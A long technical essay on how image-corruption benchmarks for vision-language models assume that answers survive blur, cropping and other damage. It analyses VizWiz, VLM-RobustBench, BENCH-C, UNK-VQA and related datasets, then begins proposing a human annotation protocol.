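The VizWiz tests above treat a model as wrong if it answers a question that crowd workers gave up on, but the workers sometimes gave up too soon. Of the 230 questions in VizWiz-LF that crowd workers had labeled unanswerable, experts answered 99 without saying that they couldn't tell. The experts also failed to answer 61 of the 370 questions labeled answerable, typically because they didn't know the object. Huh and colleagues write that experts and crowd workers agreed on 52 percent of the questions, but these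 counts give 73 percent (derived), which matches the figure in their results table.

Many of the 99 result from how the answers were counted. Huh and colleagues used the crowd's most common answer, and people who do answer can split their votes by writing the same answer differently. When someone asked for the names of all the spices in a cabinet, the expert read them off the jars, but several workers wrote "unanswerable" and two others listed the same four seasonings in different orders.

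Each question had only one expert, who may also have been guessing. Still, a model that always agreed with the experts would decline only 57 percent of the questions labeled unanswerable, so a perfect score on the VizWiz label isn't the right target. LLaVA with its instruction matched the label better than the experts did because it declined more of the questions the crowd had given up on, which doesn't mean it extracted more information from the photographs.

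A model could plausibly read text in a very dark photograph that no person can read. A picture that looks black on a screen may contain small differences in brightness, which a program can amplify until the text appears. The VizWiz privacy reviewers removed some poor photographs out of a similar concern that hidden details could be recovered. Blur is harder to undo because it mixes neighboring points together, and noise then hides what remains.

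A correct answer alone wouldn't prove that a model had done this. *Diagnosing Visual Ignorance in Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes a model that gave the right answer to a question at every level of blur. As the blur increased, the numbers it claimed to read from the picture changed, but it always arrived at the same correct difference between them. Nor does a specific answer prove it. In *Learning to See Before Seeing* (2025), researchers asked models which of four things was visible in an image but supplied no image. GPT-5 answered "a person's arm" and Gemini 2.5 Pro chose a purple and white striped wall. (The question asked for a single phrase, which left little room to object.)

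Researchers can check whether a model is guessing by removing the image and asking again. *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra's score on 522 visual tasks fell from 53.6 to 6.6 percent when the images were removed. Without them, the model passed 67 tasks at least once in three attempts but only 4 all three times, as one would expect from guesses. For a blurred soup can, covering only the label would be a fairer test, because removing the whole image also removes the red color that suggests tomato.

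If several people independently read "tomato" on a can in a degraded photograph and a clear photograph confirms it, the answer was visible, and a model that missed it made an error. If nobody can read the label, a model may still be able to recover the answer from the image file. A correct reply shouldn't then count as a mistake, but it needs to be checked for guessing before it counts as reading.

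## The assumption that a corrupted image keeps its answer

Corruption suites depend on label preservation, the assumption that the original answer is still correct, and still visible, after a program changes the image. The argument for it, which developers of such suites rarely spell out, goes roughly like this:

1. The corruption is superficial. It changes the pixels but not what the picture shows.
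2. People could therefore still answer the question correctly.
3. The model was right about the clean image and wrong about the corrupted one.
4. The error is therefore the model's fault.

This assumption is mostly reasonable for ImageNet-C, because the label usually names something large in the photograph, and a toucan stays recognizable even when quite blurred. In VQA, however, people can ask many different things about one photograph.

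Whether a corrupted image keeps its answer depends on the question. If a program blurs a photograph of a kitchen with a medicine bottle on the counter, anyone can still answer "What room is this?" from the sink and the stove, but perhaps nobody can answer "What does the label say?" Severity settings can't fix this, because they don't take the question into account. The strongest Gaussian blur in VLM-RobustBench, for example, has a radius of 2.5 pixels in every picture, which would leave letters a hundred pixels tall legible but might make letters ten pixels tall unreadable.

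Sui, Li and colleagues (2025) write in *Diagnosing Corruption-Induced Reliability Failures in Vision-Language Models* that people can often still recognize and reason about a degraded scene. The two works they cite are about image classification, so they are weak evidence about whether people can read small print. Sui and colleagues also point out that if only the image changes, and not the question or the options, any change in the results can be traced to its source. This shows that the corruption caused the error, but not that the model is at fault.

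### Corruptions that change the answer

Some corruptions leave everything visible but make the old answer wrong. The strongest hue shift in VLM-RobustBench rotates colors 90 degrees on the color wheel, which can make a green shirt blue. A model asked the shirt's color then scores zero for correctly answering "blue". Mirroring an image swaps left and right, and adding artificial snow changes the answer to "What is the weather like?"

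Saxena and colleagues include seven changes that have no severity levels, among them mirroring and color inversion. Averaged over nine models, these lowered accuracy on MMBench as follows:

| Change | Drop in points |
|---|---|
| Upside-down flip | 10.3 |
| Inverted colors | 10.1 |
| Left-right flip | 6.9 |
| Grayscale | 3.2 |
| Swapped color channels | 3.2 |

They call the upside-down flip and the color inversion trivial, and they call the drops catastrophic failures. This is fair for many questions, since people can still count the chairs in a color-inverted photograph. But someone who saw only that photograph would also get the color of the chairs wrong. The published averages don't show how many of the new errors come from such questions.

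### What three recent suites check

Sui and colleagues introduced BENCH-C, a set of questions chosen because corruption affects models' answers to them. *Are Reasoning Vision-Language Models Robust to Semantic Visual Distractions?* (Sun, Zhan and colleagues, 2026) introduced Distract-Bench, which mainly tests whether irrelevant additions to a picture mislead models. The paper also includes tests on a conventional set of corruptions for comparison.

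| | VLM-RobustBench | BENCH-C | Distract-Bench's corruption set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corruptions | 49, including blur, noise, weather, color, geometry and masks | 19, in five families: lighting and color, blur, noise, weather, digital artifacts | 20: noise, blur, weather, appearance, and a blank image |
| Severities | Three for 42 of them, one for the other 7 | Five | Five for most |
| Questions | 1,401 from two benchmarks | 849 from six benchmarks | 14,956 from eight benchmarks |
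| Models | 11 | 13 | 8 |
| Described check that people can still answer | None | None | None |

In VLM-RobustBench, the most harmful corruption was the strongest upsampling, which lowered the scores of the nine models in the main comparison by 26 to 34 points on MMBench. This is puzzling because enlarging a picture doesn't by itself remove anything. The written description gives only the enlargement factor, 6, and the word "interpolation". If the program shows the whole enlarged picture, people could answer as before, and the drop is due to the models or to how they process large images. If it crops the picture back to its original size, only 1/36 of the scene remains (derived) and many answers are gone. Asking a few people to answer the questions would have shown whether the images kept their answers.

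On BENCH-C, corruption lowered accuracy by 4.0 to 11.5 points, depending on the model. These are net figures, since 23 percent of the answers that were right on clean images became wrong after corruption, while 10 percent of the wrong answers became right.

Sun and colleagues found that corruption lowered scores much more on some tests than on others. Qwen2.5-VL fell from 81.8 to 54.0 percent on ChartQA, which asks about charts, and from 92.3 to 73.0 percent on TextVQA, which asks about text in photographs. On HallusionBench, a test of hallucination and visual illusions, it fell only from 68.4 to 64.7 percent. This pattern could arise because corruption erased small print or because the model misread print that was still legible.

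The corruptions are described as "preserving the underlying task semantics", but one of them removes the image completely, leaving no chart to read. Its effect on the averages is limited. If all 20 corruptions count equally, it accounts for at most about 4 of the 28 points lost on ChartQA (derived). Axis labels erased by any of the other 19 could matter more.

Sun and colleagues were much more careful with the added distractions. Human experts examined every edited picture, partly to make sure the addition didn't affect the correct answer, and kept 506 of the initial 800 questions. Qwen2.5-VL lost 6.3 points on these. Because of this check, that drop is better evidence of model error than the larger drops under corruption.

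### Splitting an accuracy drop

With one more measurement, it is possible to work out how much of a drop comes from lost answers. This is the retained-answer rate *R*, the share of questions that people can still answer after a given corruption at a given severity. Let *C* be the model's accuracy on clean images, *A* its accuracy on the corrupted images whose answers survive, and *g* how often it matches the old answer by luck when the answer is gone. Its score on the corrupted images is

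$$S = R\,A + (1 - R)\,g$$

and the drop splits into two parts:

$$C - S = \underbrace{(1 - R)(C - g)}_{\text{lost answers}} + \underbrace{R\,(C - A)}_{\text{model errors}}$$

Say that a model gets 80 percent of 1,000 questions right on clean images. After blurring, people can still answer 800 of them. The model gets 75 percent of those right and matches the old answer to 20 percent of the other 200 by luck (all numbers are invented):

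| | Questions | Right before blurring | Right after | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer retained | 800 | 640 | 600 | 4 |
| Answer lost | 200 | 160 | 40 | 12 |
| Total | 1,000 | 800 | 640 | 16 |

The score falls from 80 to 64 percent. A corruption suite would count all 16 points as model error, but only 4 are due to the model.

This calculation assumes that the model's clean accuracy is 80 percent in both groups. Questions that blur makes unanswerable often concern fine detail, which may be harder for the model even in a clean picture. If its clean accuracy is 70 percent on those 200 questions, it must be 82.5 percent on the others, and the split becomes 10 points from lost answers and 6 from the model. This assumption is unnecessary in a suite, which already includes the model's answers to the clean images. Once people have sorted the questions into the two groups, they can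 count how many of those answers are correct in each.

Without *R*, the drop does little to show how much the model is at fault. With the same clean accuracy and luck, a 16-point drop is consistent with 27 percent of the answers disappearing and the model making no new errors, or with every answer surviving and the model making all the new errors (both derived).

The no-image test in VLM-RobustBench helps narrow this range. The nine models averaged about 41 percent on MMBench without any picture (derived), which is a rough value for *g*. Saxena and colleagues divide each drop by the difference between clean and no-image accuracy, which is (*C* − *S*)/(*C* − *g*) in the notation above. They call the result relative corruption error and interpret it as the share of the picture's benefit that the corruption destroys. If the model makes no new errors on retained questions, it equals 1 − *R*,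 the share of answers that would have to be lost to explain the whole drop.

On MMBench, relative corruption error averages 1.6 percent at low severity, 4.0 percent at medium and 9.7 percent at high. Even if lost answers caused the entire drop, low-severity corruptions would have removed fewer than 2 percent of the answers on average. This suggests that mild corruption usually preserves the label, at least on a multiple-choice test with many easy questions. For the strongest upsampling, the error is 65.6 percent, and lost answers could explain almost any share of that drop.

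The real share of lost answers could be higher, because models can usually guess better from a damaged picture than from no picture. Even when blurred, a red can suggests tomato soup. If models guessed 60 percent of lost answers correctly, the high-severity figure would rise from 9.7 to about 16 percent (derived).

### Choosing questions that corruption affects

To build BENCH-C, Sui and colleagues began with 4,000 questions and looked for those whose answers varied as severity increased. They ran three small models on each question, collected the five answers for each corruption, and calculated

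$$G = \frac{K}{K-1}\left(1 - \sum_{k=1}^{K} \pi_k^2\right)$$

where *K* is the number of options and π*ₖ* is the share of the five answers that chose option *k*. A model that always gives the same answer scores 0. They kept a question only if all three models varied under at least one corruption, which left 1,750. From these they chose 849 by adding the average of *G* to a measure of how different each question and picture was from those already chosen.

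The trouble is that *G* measures whether the answers vary, and not why. Here are four invented cases with four options, where A is correct:

| Answers at severities 1 to 5 | Possible explanation | *G* (derived) |
|---|---|---|
| A, A, A, A, A | The answer is visible and the model sees it | 0 |
| A, A, B, A, C | The answer is visible but the model is unreliable | 0.75 |
| A, A, A, B, C | The answer disappears after severity 3 and the model guesses | 0.75 |
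| B, B, B, B, B | The answer is gone and the model always makes the same guess | 0 |

The method can therefore select a question just as easily because its answer is lost as because the model is fragile. If the answer is gone from the start and a model guesses at random among four options, *G* averages 0.8 (derived). The method misses lost answers only when the models keep making the same guess.

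Selection also made web pages, image retrieval, maps and charts more common, and coarse perception and driving less common. Sui and colleagues explain that the favored categories depend on fine detail, layout and text. Blur and pixelation erase these first, so the selected questions probably include a higher share of lost answers than the original 4,000, though how much higher is unknown. The three models used for selection are small and may answer inconsistently about map labels that any person could read.

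Sui and colleagues say that BENCH-C isn't meant to estimate how common failures are. That limit is sensible, but it doesn't address whether individual questions can still be answered, and a model that can't read an illegible street name hasn't made an error. People could answer samples of the chosen and rejected questions at each severity to test whether selection favors questions whose answers are no longer visible in the image.

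Lost answers also distort the suite's main new measure, the Robustness Alignment Score, which falls when corruption widens the gap between a model's confidence in its top choice and that choice's correctness (1 if right, 0 if wrong). Suppose a model gives the right answer with 90 percent confidence on the clean image, a gap of 0.1. Blur then erases the label, and the model spreads its confidence almost evenly over four options. If its top choice is now wrong, the gap is about 0.25 and the score is about −0.15. If the top choice happens to be right, the gap is about 0.75 and the score is about −0.65 (derived). The score is negative in both cases, even though the model's low confidence is appropriate.

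### Mild corruptions and model rankings

Defenders of corruption suites can reply that mild corruptions rarely remove an answer, and the results mostly support them. At low severity, MMBench accuracy fell by at most one point for 80 percent of the model-corruption pairs in VLM-RobustBench (derived). Erol (2026), in *Edge Reliability Gap in Vision-Language Models*, blurred 100 images on which two models had both been correct, at roughly the second of ImageNet-C's five severities. Each model was still correct on 97 of them, probably not by luck in most cases, so nearly all the answers must have survived.

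Multiple choice also helps keep a question answerable when the image is corrupted. The length of the words may be enough to tell "tomato" from "chicken noodle" on a blurred can, while an open question about the same can requires more detail.

But even a mild setting can do harm. Solarization inverts the brightest parts of a picture, and even the mildest version in VLM-RobustBench turns a white plate black. It lowered MMBench accuracy by 5.6 points on average. Keeping only mild settings would also leave out the very poor photographs that make up a good part of VizWiz.

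A second defense is that lost answers affect every model equally, so comparisons between models still hold. All models see the same images and therefore have the same *R*. If they also guess correctly at the same rate on questions whose answers are lost, the difference between two scores is *R* times the difference in accuracy on retained questions. In that case, lost answers bring the scores closer together but don't change their order.

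Models don't all benefit equally from lucky guesses, however, especially if some of them decline to answer. Suppose that *R* is 80 percent, and compare the model from the earlier example, which scored 64 percent, with a second model that gets 77 percent of the retained questions right and declines to answer when the answer is gone. The second model scores 0.8 × 77 = 61.6 percent, so it ranks lower even though it is better at reading damaged pictures and at recognizing when it can't answer.

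Ranking models by how far they drop penalizes those with higher clean accuracy, because the part of the drop due to lost answers, (1 − *R*)(*C* − *g*), is larger for them. With *R* at 80 percent and accuracy from guessing, *g*, at 20 percent, a model that scores 90 percent on clean images loses 14 points without making any new errors on retained questions, while one that scores 60 percent loses 8.

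The BENCH-C results look much like this. Of the 13 models, Qwen2.5-VL had the highest clean accuracy, 66.7 percent, and the largest drop, 11.5 points. Emu3-Chat had the lowest clean accuracy, 35.2 percent, and lost 4.1 points. Qwen2.5-VL therefore ranks last by size of drop, although it ranks first by accuracy on corrupted images. Real fragility could produce the same pattern, but the ranking by corrupted accuracy depends less than the ranking by drop on whether the corrupted images still contained the answers.

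Lost answers can also make models seem more alike than they are. Sun and colleagues compared models trained for step-by-step reasoning with the base models they came from. On questions that both models in a pair had answered correctly on clean images, the two agreed under corruption 91.1 percent of the time on average. Shared errors made up 67.5 percent of all errors that either model made. Sun and colleagues conclude that models largely inherit their robustness to corruption. This may be right, but two unrelated models would also fail together on a blank image. On the 506 questions in Distract-Bench, the overlap in errors was 38 percent under corruption and 25 percent with human-checked distractions. Lost answers may explain some of that difference.

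### Synthetic corruptions and VizWiz flaws

The suites also leave out much of what makes photographs unusable for blind people:

| VizWiz flaw | Share of photographs | VLM-RobustBench | BENCH-C | Distract-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bad framing | 55.6% | No cropping | No such family | No cropping |
| Blur | 41.0% | Five kinds | Yes | Five kinds |
| Rotation | 17.5% | Up to 30 degrees, and an upside-down flip | No such family | No |
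| Too dark | 5.6% | Yes | Lighting changes | Brightness changes |
| Too bright | 5.3% | Yes | Lighting changes | Brightness changes |
| Obstruction | 3.6% | Three kinds of mask | Spatter | Spatter |

Corruption benchmarks cover blur well but almost never include cropping, the most common flaw in VizWiz. Cropping would be easy to program, but developers may avoid it because it so obviously breaks label preservation. Even a slight crop can remove the answer, for example by cutting off an expiration date. Leaving cropping out makes the assumption that a corrupted image keeps its answer look safer than it would be for real photographs. The masks in VLM-RobustBench can also remove the answer by covering what the question is about.

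Rotation is only partly covered. A phone held sideways turns the picture by 90 degrees, three times the largest angle in VLM-RobustBench. This difference matters less for whether the answer is lost, because people can turn the picture back. A drop in accuracy under rotation is therefore mostly due to the model.

Noise and weather, by contrast, make up 9 of the 49 corruptions in VLM-RobustBench and 8 of the 20 in Distract-Bench, not counting the blank image. Neither is on the VizWiz list of flaws, and workers rarely reported a flaw that wasn't on it, so frost and snow must be rare. Noise may be more common than this suggests, since some workers probably ticked "too dark" for a grainy picture taken in a dim room. Fog and snow matter more for a self-driving car, but an average over all corruptions is a poor measure of how well a model will handle a blind person's photographs.

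All three suites apply corruptions one at a time. Sui and colleagues choose this because it makes the cause of a change easier to identify, and they acknowledge that it doesn't cover mixed damage. In VizWiz, many of the unrecognizable photographs are both blurred and badly framed.

Two corruptions together can remove an answer that survives either one alone. Most people can read "Tide" on a package through moderate blur, and if a crop leaves only "Tid", they can guess the rest. If those three letters are also blurred, they may not be able to identify the product. The retained-answer rate for blur and cropping combined therefore can't be calculated from their separate rates, and people have to look at images that have both.

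## Datasets that alter images and ask annotators again

Measuring how many answers still hold after an image is corrupted requires showing people the altered image and asking the questions again. The corruption suites omit this step, but some datasets built to test abstention include at least part of it. Most of their alterations are cruder than blur or noise, such as covering an object with a black shape or cropping through the middle of it.

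### Masked, patched and swapped images

Guo, Jiao and colleagues (2023), in *UNK-VQA*, took questions from VQA 2.0, left out those with yes/no answers, and changed either the image or the question in one of five ways:

| Change | What it does |
|---|---|
| Masking | Blacks out an object that the question or the answer mentions |
| Copy-and-move | Covers that object with a resized patch from elsewhere in the picture, such as the floor |
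| Image replacement | Swaps in a similar picture without the relevant objects |
| Word replacement | Exchanges a noun in the question for a related one, such as "tunnel" for "bridge" |
| Negation | Adds or removes a word such as "not" |

To replace an image, a program finds the 50 pictures most similar to the original and favors those with few of the objects named in the question and answer. A question about a bathroom is then paired with a picture of another bathroom, because a beach would make the mismatch too easy to spot. Zhang, Ho and Vasconcelos (2023), in *Toward Unsupervised Realistic Visual Question Answering*, also complained that existing datasets had too many easy unanswerable questions.

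At least three Mechanical Turk workers judged each altered item, and the majority decided whether it was answerable. Workers who found it unanswerable chose one of four reasons: the question was unclear, it required higher-level knowledge, the image lacked something important, or there were several possible answers. Workers who found it answerable chose which of three answers was right: the original answer, the BLIP model's answer to the altered item, or a random answer to a similar question.

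Of the five image changes, masking made questions unanswerable most often, as expected, since it targets the object the question is about. Guo and colleagues chart how often each change left the question answerable but don't give the rates in the text.

Guo and colleagues report how the answers changed for all five changes together. Among the questions that people could still answer, 35.7 percent kept the original answer and 43.6 percent changed to BLIP's answer. The other 20.7 percent (by subtraction) presumably changed to the random answer. Most of the questions that were still answerable therefore got a new answer. In a sample record published with the data, the answer to the altered question, "What is the man wearing on his lips?", changed from "glasses" to "nothing".

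The 35.7 percent includes items whose question changed, so it isn't an estimate for corrupted images. It may also be too low. In one published example the original answer is "Banana" and BLIP's is "Bananas", so a worker who preferred the plural would count as having changed the answer. And if a fifth of the answers really were random ones, some workers probably settled for the least bad option. Still, the result shows why anyone building a corruption suite has to ask people for the answer itself and not only whether they could give one.

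The four reasons turned out to be less informative. Kim, Song and Lim (2026), in *Visual Dependence Does Not Imply Answerability*, drew 5,000 unanswerable items from the public release, 1,000 for each kind of change:

| Reason | Share of unanswerable items |
|---|---|
| Hard to understand | 34.9% |
| Requires higher-level knowledge | 23.4% |
| Image lacks something important | 22.6% |
| Several plausible answers | 19.2% |

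Three of the five changes alter the image, so they account for 3,000 of these items. Even if every "image lacks something" label belonged to one of them, that reason would cover only 38 percent of the altered images (derived). For most of the masked, patched or swapped pictures, workers gave a reason that doesn't mention the image. The list of reasons may partly explain this. It has no option for a picture that is too poor to use, although VizWiz did, and a person who sees a black shape and the question "What fruit is this?" could reasonably call the question hard to understand.

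Kim and colleagues also looked for signals inside a model that might replace the human labels. They removed the part of each picture that the question seemed to be about and measured how much less confident InstructBLIP, a 2023 model, became in its answer. Confidence fell by 0.143 on average, compared with 0.026 when they removed a random area of the same size, so the model was using the relevant part. But the size of the fall didn't help separate answerable from unanswerable items, since a model can depend heavily on a smudged label and still misread it. An answerable item ranked above an unanswerable one 50.04 percent of the time, about the rate expected by chance.

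### Cropping until a model fails

Liu, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Right this way*, worked with the VizWiz photographs themselves. They wanted to train models to tell a blind photographer which way to move the camera, and they needed badly framed pictures for which the right direction was known. They made them from answerable VizWiz questions whose visual evidence someone had already outlined in the photograph:

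1. A model answers the question about the full photograph. If it is wrong, the question is dropped.
2. A program draws a box around the object, divides it into ten zones in each direction, and crops the picture through one of them, so that part of the object remains.
3. The model answers again.
4. If it is still right, the training label is "leave it unchanged". If it is now wrong, the label is the direction that would bring the missing part back.

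The answer therefore counts as lost when the model fails, even if a person could still find it. Suppose a crop leaves only "toma" on a soup can. Most people would still say tomato, but if the model doesn't, the training label is an instruction to move the camera. That instruction is sensible for an app that runs on this model, since the user needs a better photograph whenever the model fails. But the labels don't separate lost answers from model errors, so they don't reliably measure whether the answer is still visible, and a different model would produce different labels for the same crops.

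The rule for being right adds another problem. Liu and colleagues calculate the share of words in the model's answer that also occur in the correct one, ignoring words like "the", and accept the answer if this precision is above a threshold:

$$\text{precision} = \frac{\text{words in the model's answer that are also in the correct answer}}{\text{words in the model's answer}}$$

If the correct answer is "tomato soup", the reply "soup" has a precision of 1, while "red can of tomato soup" has a precision of 2/4 (both derived). A crop that removes the flavor can therefore seem harmless, because the model then gives the shorter answer, which still has full precision.

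For their test set, Liu and colleagues asked 26 annotators to judge whether moving the camera might help with about 1,400 unanswerable questions from the VizWiz validation set. The annotators thought it might for 291 questions, thought it unlikely for 230, and disagreed about the remaining 880 or so (derived).

The 291 questions are about 21 percent of the total (derived). The earlier estimate from the VizWiz flaw labels attributed 5.2 of 28.7 points, or 18 percent of unanswerable questions, to bad framing. It is encouraging that two such different methods give similar figures, but the disagreements mean the true figure could be much higher. Also, nobody took the second photograph, so the annotators had to imagine what lay outside the frame. With a cropped clean image, they could have looked at the original.

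### Photographing the same scene twice

The Visibility Benchmark, or *VB*, has a second photograph for every scene. Its 100 sets each consist of two photographs and two yes/no questions. The photographs differ in one physical detail. For example, the photographer moved closer to a sign, shifted an object that was in the way, or brought a laundry basket into the frame. The questions differ by a small change of wording that reverses the answer. For a distant sign, a set could look like this (the second question is an illustration):

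| | "Is the text readable?" | "Is the text unreadable?" |
|---|---|---|
| From far away | No | Yes |
| From close up | Yes | No |

The flip rate for images is the share of sets in which the model is also right about the second photograph, counting only sets in which it is right about the first photograph and first question. A model that always says "no" has a flip rate of zero, even though it gets every first item right. Separate scores for the two photographs would hide this. Six of the nine models tested had a higher flip rate when the question changed than when the photograph did.

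The pairs show whether a judgment changes when the evidence does. They are weaker evidence of whether it stays the same when only irrelevant details change, because every physical change in *VB* is meant to reverse the answer. A control photograph in which something irrelevant has moved but the sign is just as readable would test this directly. In a corruption suite, questions that can still be answered from the blurred image could serve as controls.

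Models must also give a code for what limits visibility. The codes include obstruction, content outside the frame, darkness or distance, a need for magnification, and things no photograph can show. These call for different remedies, so they are more useful to a photographer than the four reasons in UNK-VQA. But a model may give only one code, and if several apply, it must choose by a fixed order that starts with obstruction. A milk carton that is half covered by a hand and also too dark would count only as obstructed. There is also no code for blur from an unsteady phone.

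The design of each set, not a vote, determines the correct answers to the main items. This is reasonable if a sign is plainly legible in one photograph and plainly illegible in the other, but the designer finds the sign easier to read because they know what it says. The main items never require a model to decline, because "No, the text isn't readable" is an ordinary correct answer, even though someone who asked what the sign says couldn't get an answer from the same photograph. *VB* also has some items for which declining is correct, and for these it requires independent annotators to agree that a careful person couldn't tell the answer.

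### Exam diagrams and documents with missing evidence

Madhusudhan, Yadav and Lacoste (2026), in *Knowing When Not to Answer*, altered much harder material. Their benchmark, MM-AQA, has 2,079 questions drawn from MMMU, a set of college-level exam questions with diagrams and other images, and MMLongBench-Doc, a set of questions about long documents. A little under half of the questions in MM-AQA are unanswerable.

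Before the program alters an image to make an exam question unanswerable, a language model judges whether the question depends on the image. If it doesn't, the program leaves the image alone, since blacking out a decorative picture would not make the question unanswerable. One alteration cuts off half the image from a random side, and another covers at least 70 percent of it with black rectangles. Another blurs the image with a radius of 18 pixels, about seven times the strongest Gaussian blur in VLM-RobustBench (derived), and masks labels and titles.

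Most of the checking is automatic. Two vision-language models check each altered item without access to the original. If both label it unanswerable, it stays. If both can answer it, the program tries another alteration, up to five times. If they disagree, a person decides. Three annotators then reviewed a sample of 200 items from each source and confirmed the label on 98 percent of the sampled unanswerable items.

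The sample suggests that few of the items are mislabeled. But the models' selection of items is still biased, as Madhusudhan and colleagues acknowledge, because the checking models belong to the same families as the tested ones. If the checkers wrongly classify an item as answerable, it may never enter the benchmark, even though similar models would fail on exactly this kind of item.

For a breakdown by type of alteration, they used Claude Sonnet 4.5 with instructions to reason step by step and a warning about the consequences of wrong answers. The table shows six of the eight types:

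| Source | What changed | Unanswerable items | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exam questions | Missing visual information (cropping, black rectangles, overlays) | 80 | 26.2% |
| Exam questions | Bars across the image, darkness or heavy blur | 60 | 43.3% |
| Exam questions | Question rewritten to ask for something the image can't show | 65 | 78.5% |
| Documents | Removed evidence (hidden pages, masked or blurred figures) | 354 | 86.4% |
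| Documents | Corrupted evidence (wrong or erased numbers, merged columns) | 196 | 71.4% |
| Documents | Added note that contradicts the document | 85 | 37.6% |

The 26.2 percent figure comes from the exam questions and the 71.4 and 86.4 percent figures come from the documents, so the difference doesn't show that a model notices a corrupted table more easily than a cropped diagram. With the warning and step-by-step reasoning, Claude declined about 47 percent of all unanswerable exam questions and 75 percent of all unanswerable document questions. Without them, it declined 1.2 and 17.0 percent, respectively.

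Comparisons within one source are safer. Madhusudhan and colleagues attribute the differences to how obvious it is that evidence is missing. A missing page is hard to overlook, but a model may try to infer the rest of a partly visible diagram. The difference between removed and corrupted evidence is about four times its standard error (derived), so it is unlikely to be chance. The difference between the two kinds of damaged exam image is only about twice its standard error (derived).

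"Corrupted evidence" also means something different here than in a corruption suite. If a program changes a sales figure in a table from 47 to 52 and nothing on the page contradicts it, any careful reader will answer 52, so the question is still answerable even though the old answer is now wrong. The program also erases some other words, which may alert readers that something is wrong, but a model that answers 52 has still read the page correctly. Corrupted-evidence edits had the highest rejection rate of all the document alterations, 22 percent, often because the checking models could recover the original number from the context.

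### Traces of editing

An edit that removes the answer can also leave a clue that it is gone, like the blanked-out table cells in TUBench. He and Chen looked for such clues in four datasets, including their own, VAD-R. They fed either the image or the question, but not both, into Qwen2.5-VL-7B and trained a small classifier on its internal activity to predict whether the item was answerable. These are the classifier's accuracies:

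| Dataset | Image alone | Image alone, easiest subset | Question alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| TUBench | 60.9% | 99.7% | 68.7% |
| MM-UPD | 54.4% | 74.7% | 90.2% |
| UNK-VQA | 52.6% | 58.1% | 54.0% |
| VAD-R | 47.6% | 48.8% | 48.2% |

The accuracy of over 99 percent applies only to the blanked-out tables; across all of TUBench, accuracy from the image alone is much lower. Clues in the wording can be a bigger problem than clues in the image. In MM-UPD, the question and its answer options are enough to classify 90 percent of the items.

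UNK-VQA contains masks and patches, yet the image alone barely predicts whether a question is labeled answerable. This is probably because the answerable items are altered pictures too. If a program blacks out a dog, people may still be able to answer a question about the dog's leash, so a black shape can appear with either label.

However, noisy labels could produce the same result, since no classifier can predict labels that are close to random. Guo and colleagues trained several models on UNK-VQA with both the image and the question, and the best of them judged answerability correctly only about 58 percent of the time. When accuracy is this low even with both inputs, the low score for the image alone is weak evidence that the edits left no useful trace.

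MM-AQA wasn't among the four datasets, but its design also seems to let a model identify unanswerable questions from image damage alone. The program alters images to make questions unanswerable, while the answerable questions apparently keep their original images. The 86.4 percent for removed evidence could therefore include cases in which Claude declined because a page was obviously damaged. One check would be to ask about an unmasked part of the same page. A model that responds only to the damage would decline that question too.

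He and Chen built VAD-R from unedited photographs in DOCCI, a collection with very detailed descriptions. They had a large model write answerable and unanswerable questions about the photographs, and removed those whose label a classifier could predict from the wording. This left 4,066 unanswerable candidates. A second model checked these against the photographs and accepted 926, or 23 percent (derived). With an equal number of answerable questions, the dataset has 1,852 items. Each unanswerable question also has at least one of six labels for what evidence is missing.

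People checked only 100 of the 1,852 items and found 93 percent of the annotations correct. The low question-only score is also less impressive than it looks, because He and Chen had already removed predictable questions using the same kind of classifier, built on the same model. Another model might still find clues in the wording. The image-only score doesn't have this weakness, since they didn't filter the photographs that way.

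For studying poor image quality, VAD-R's larger drawback is that none of its images have been degraded. Without damaged copies to compare with clean ones, the dataset can't be used to measure how many answers a given blur removes. *VB* comes closer to having both advantages, because its photographs are unedited and still come in pairs. But it has only 100 sets, because someone has to arrange and photograph every scene.

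### Whether corruption suites have the same problem

A corruption suite applies the same blur to every image, and some questions will survive it while others won't. In principle, the blur then reveals nothing about the label. This holds at a single severity, but not when results from several severities are combined. Suppose people judge 100 questions at each of three levels (all numbers are invented):

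| Blur | Answerable | Unanswerable |
|---|---|---|
| Mild | 95 | 5 |
| Medium | 80 | 20 |
| Strong | 40 | 60 |

A program that only measures blur and declines to answer at the strong level would correctly decline 60 of the 85 unanswerable questions (71 percent) and wrongly decline 40 of the 215 answerable ones (19 percent). It ignores the question entirely, yet these overall rates make it look fairly good at recognizing when an answer has been lost. Within the strong level, it declines every question, so it can't distinguish answerable questions from unanswerable ones. Abstention results therefore need to be reported separately for each corruption and severity.

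Even then, the protection works only where answerable and unanswerable questions are both common. On the blank images in Distract-Bench, every question that depends on the picture is unanswerable, so a model can predict the label for these questions from the image alone. At the mildest settings, nearly every question is answerable, so a model that never declines to answer scores almost perfectly.

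The questions can also contain clues about whether they are answerable. Under strong blur, most questions about small print are unanswerable and most questions about color are still answerable, so a model could score well by declining whenever someone asks it to read. Unlike an editing trace, this clue is relevant to answerability, because the question determines how much detail the picture has to show. But a model that relied on it alone would also decline to read a blurred stop sign that fills most of the picture.

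A suite can counter both kinds of clue by pairing its items. It can ask "What room is this?" and "What does the label say?" about the blurred photograph of a kitchen, so that one question is answerable and the other is not. It can also ask the question about the label with a photograph in which the blurred print is still large enough to read. The sets of four in *VB* are balanced in this way, with one "yes" and one "no" for each photograph and each question. However, the main score leaves out the fourth item, and a model that always answers "yes" gets two thirds of the remaining items right (derived).

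## An annotation protocol for corrupted visual question answering

To find out which answers people can still get from a corrupted picture, a suite could label corrupted pictures the way VizWiz labeled real ones. People who have never seen a better version of the picture would either answer the question or say that they can't. This protocol is a proposal based on the evidence so far.

The protocol's closest precedent is an audit in *Modality Fault Lines* (Kang, Wu and colleagues, 2026), which corrupted the text, images and audio of 273 multiple-choice questions. Annotators answered from the corrupted version. After the software locked their answer, they saw the original and judged whether the answer still held. For the most damaging visual corruption, it held for 92.4 percent of a sample. On the questions that passed, people's accuracy fell by 2.2 points and the models' by 11.0, so most of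 the models' drop was due to the models themselves. However, the audit covered only a few conditions, and the main results exclude images that annotators couldn't interpret. The protocol checks every condition and keeps the unanswerable questions, because they test whether a model declines when it should.

### Questions and photographs

The suite uses 100 clear photographs with two questions each, one that needs little detail and one that needs a lot. The 200 questions fall into four groups of 50:

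| Detail needed | Example |
|---|---|
| Scene or large object | What room is this? |
| Color or shape | What color is the shirt? |
| Large print | What brand is this cereal? |
| Small print | How many tablets should I take? |

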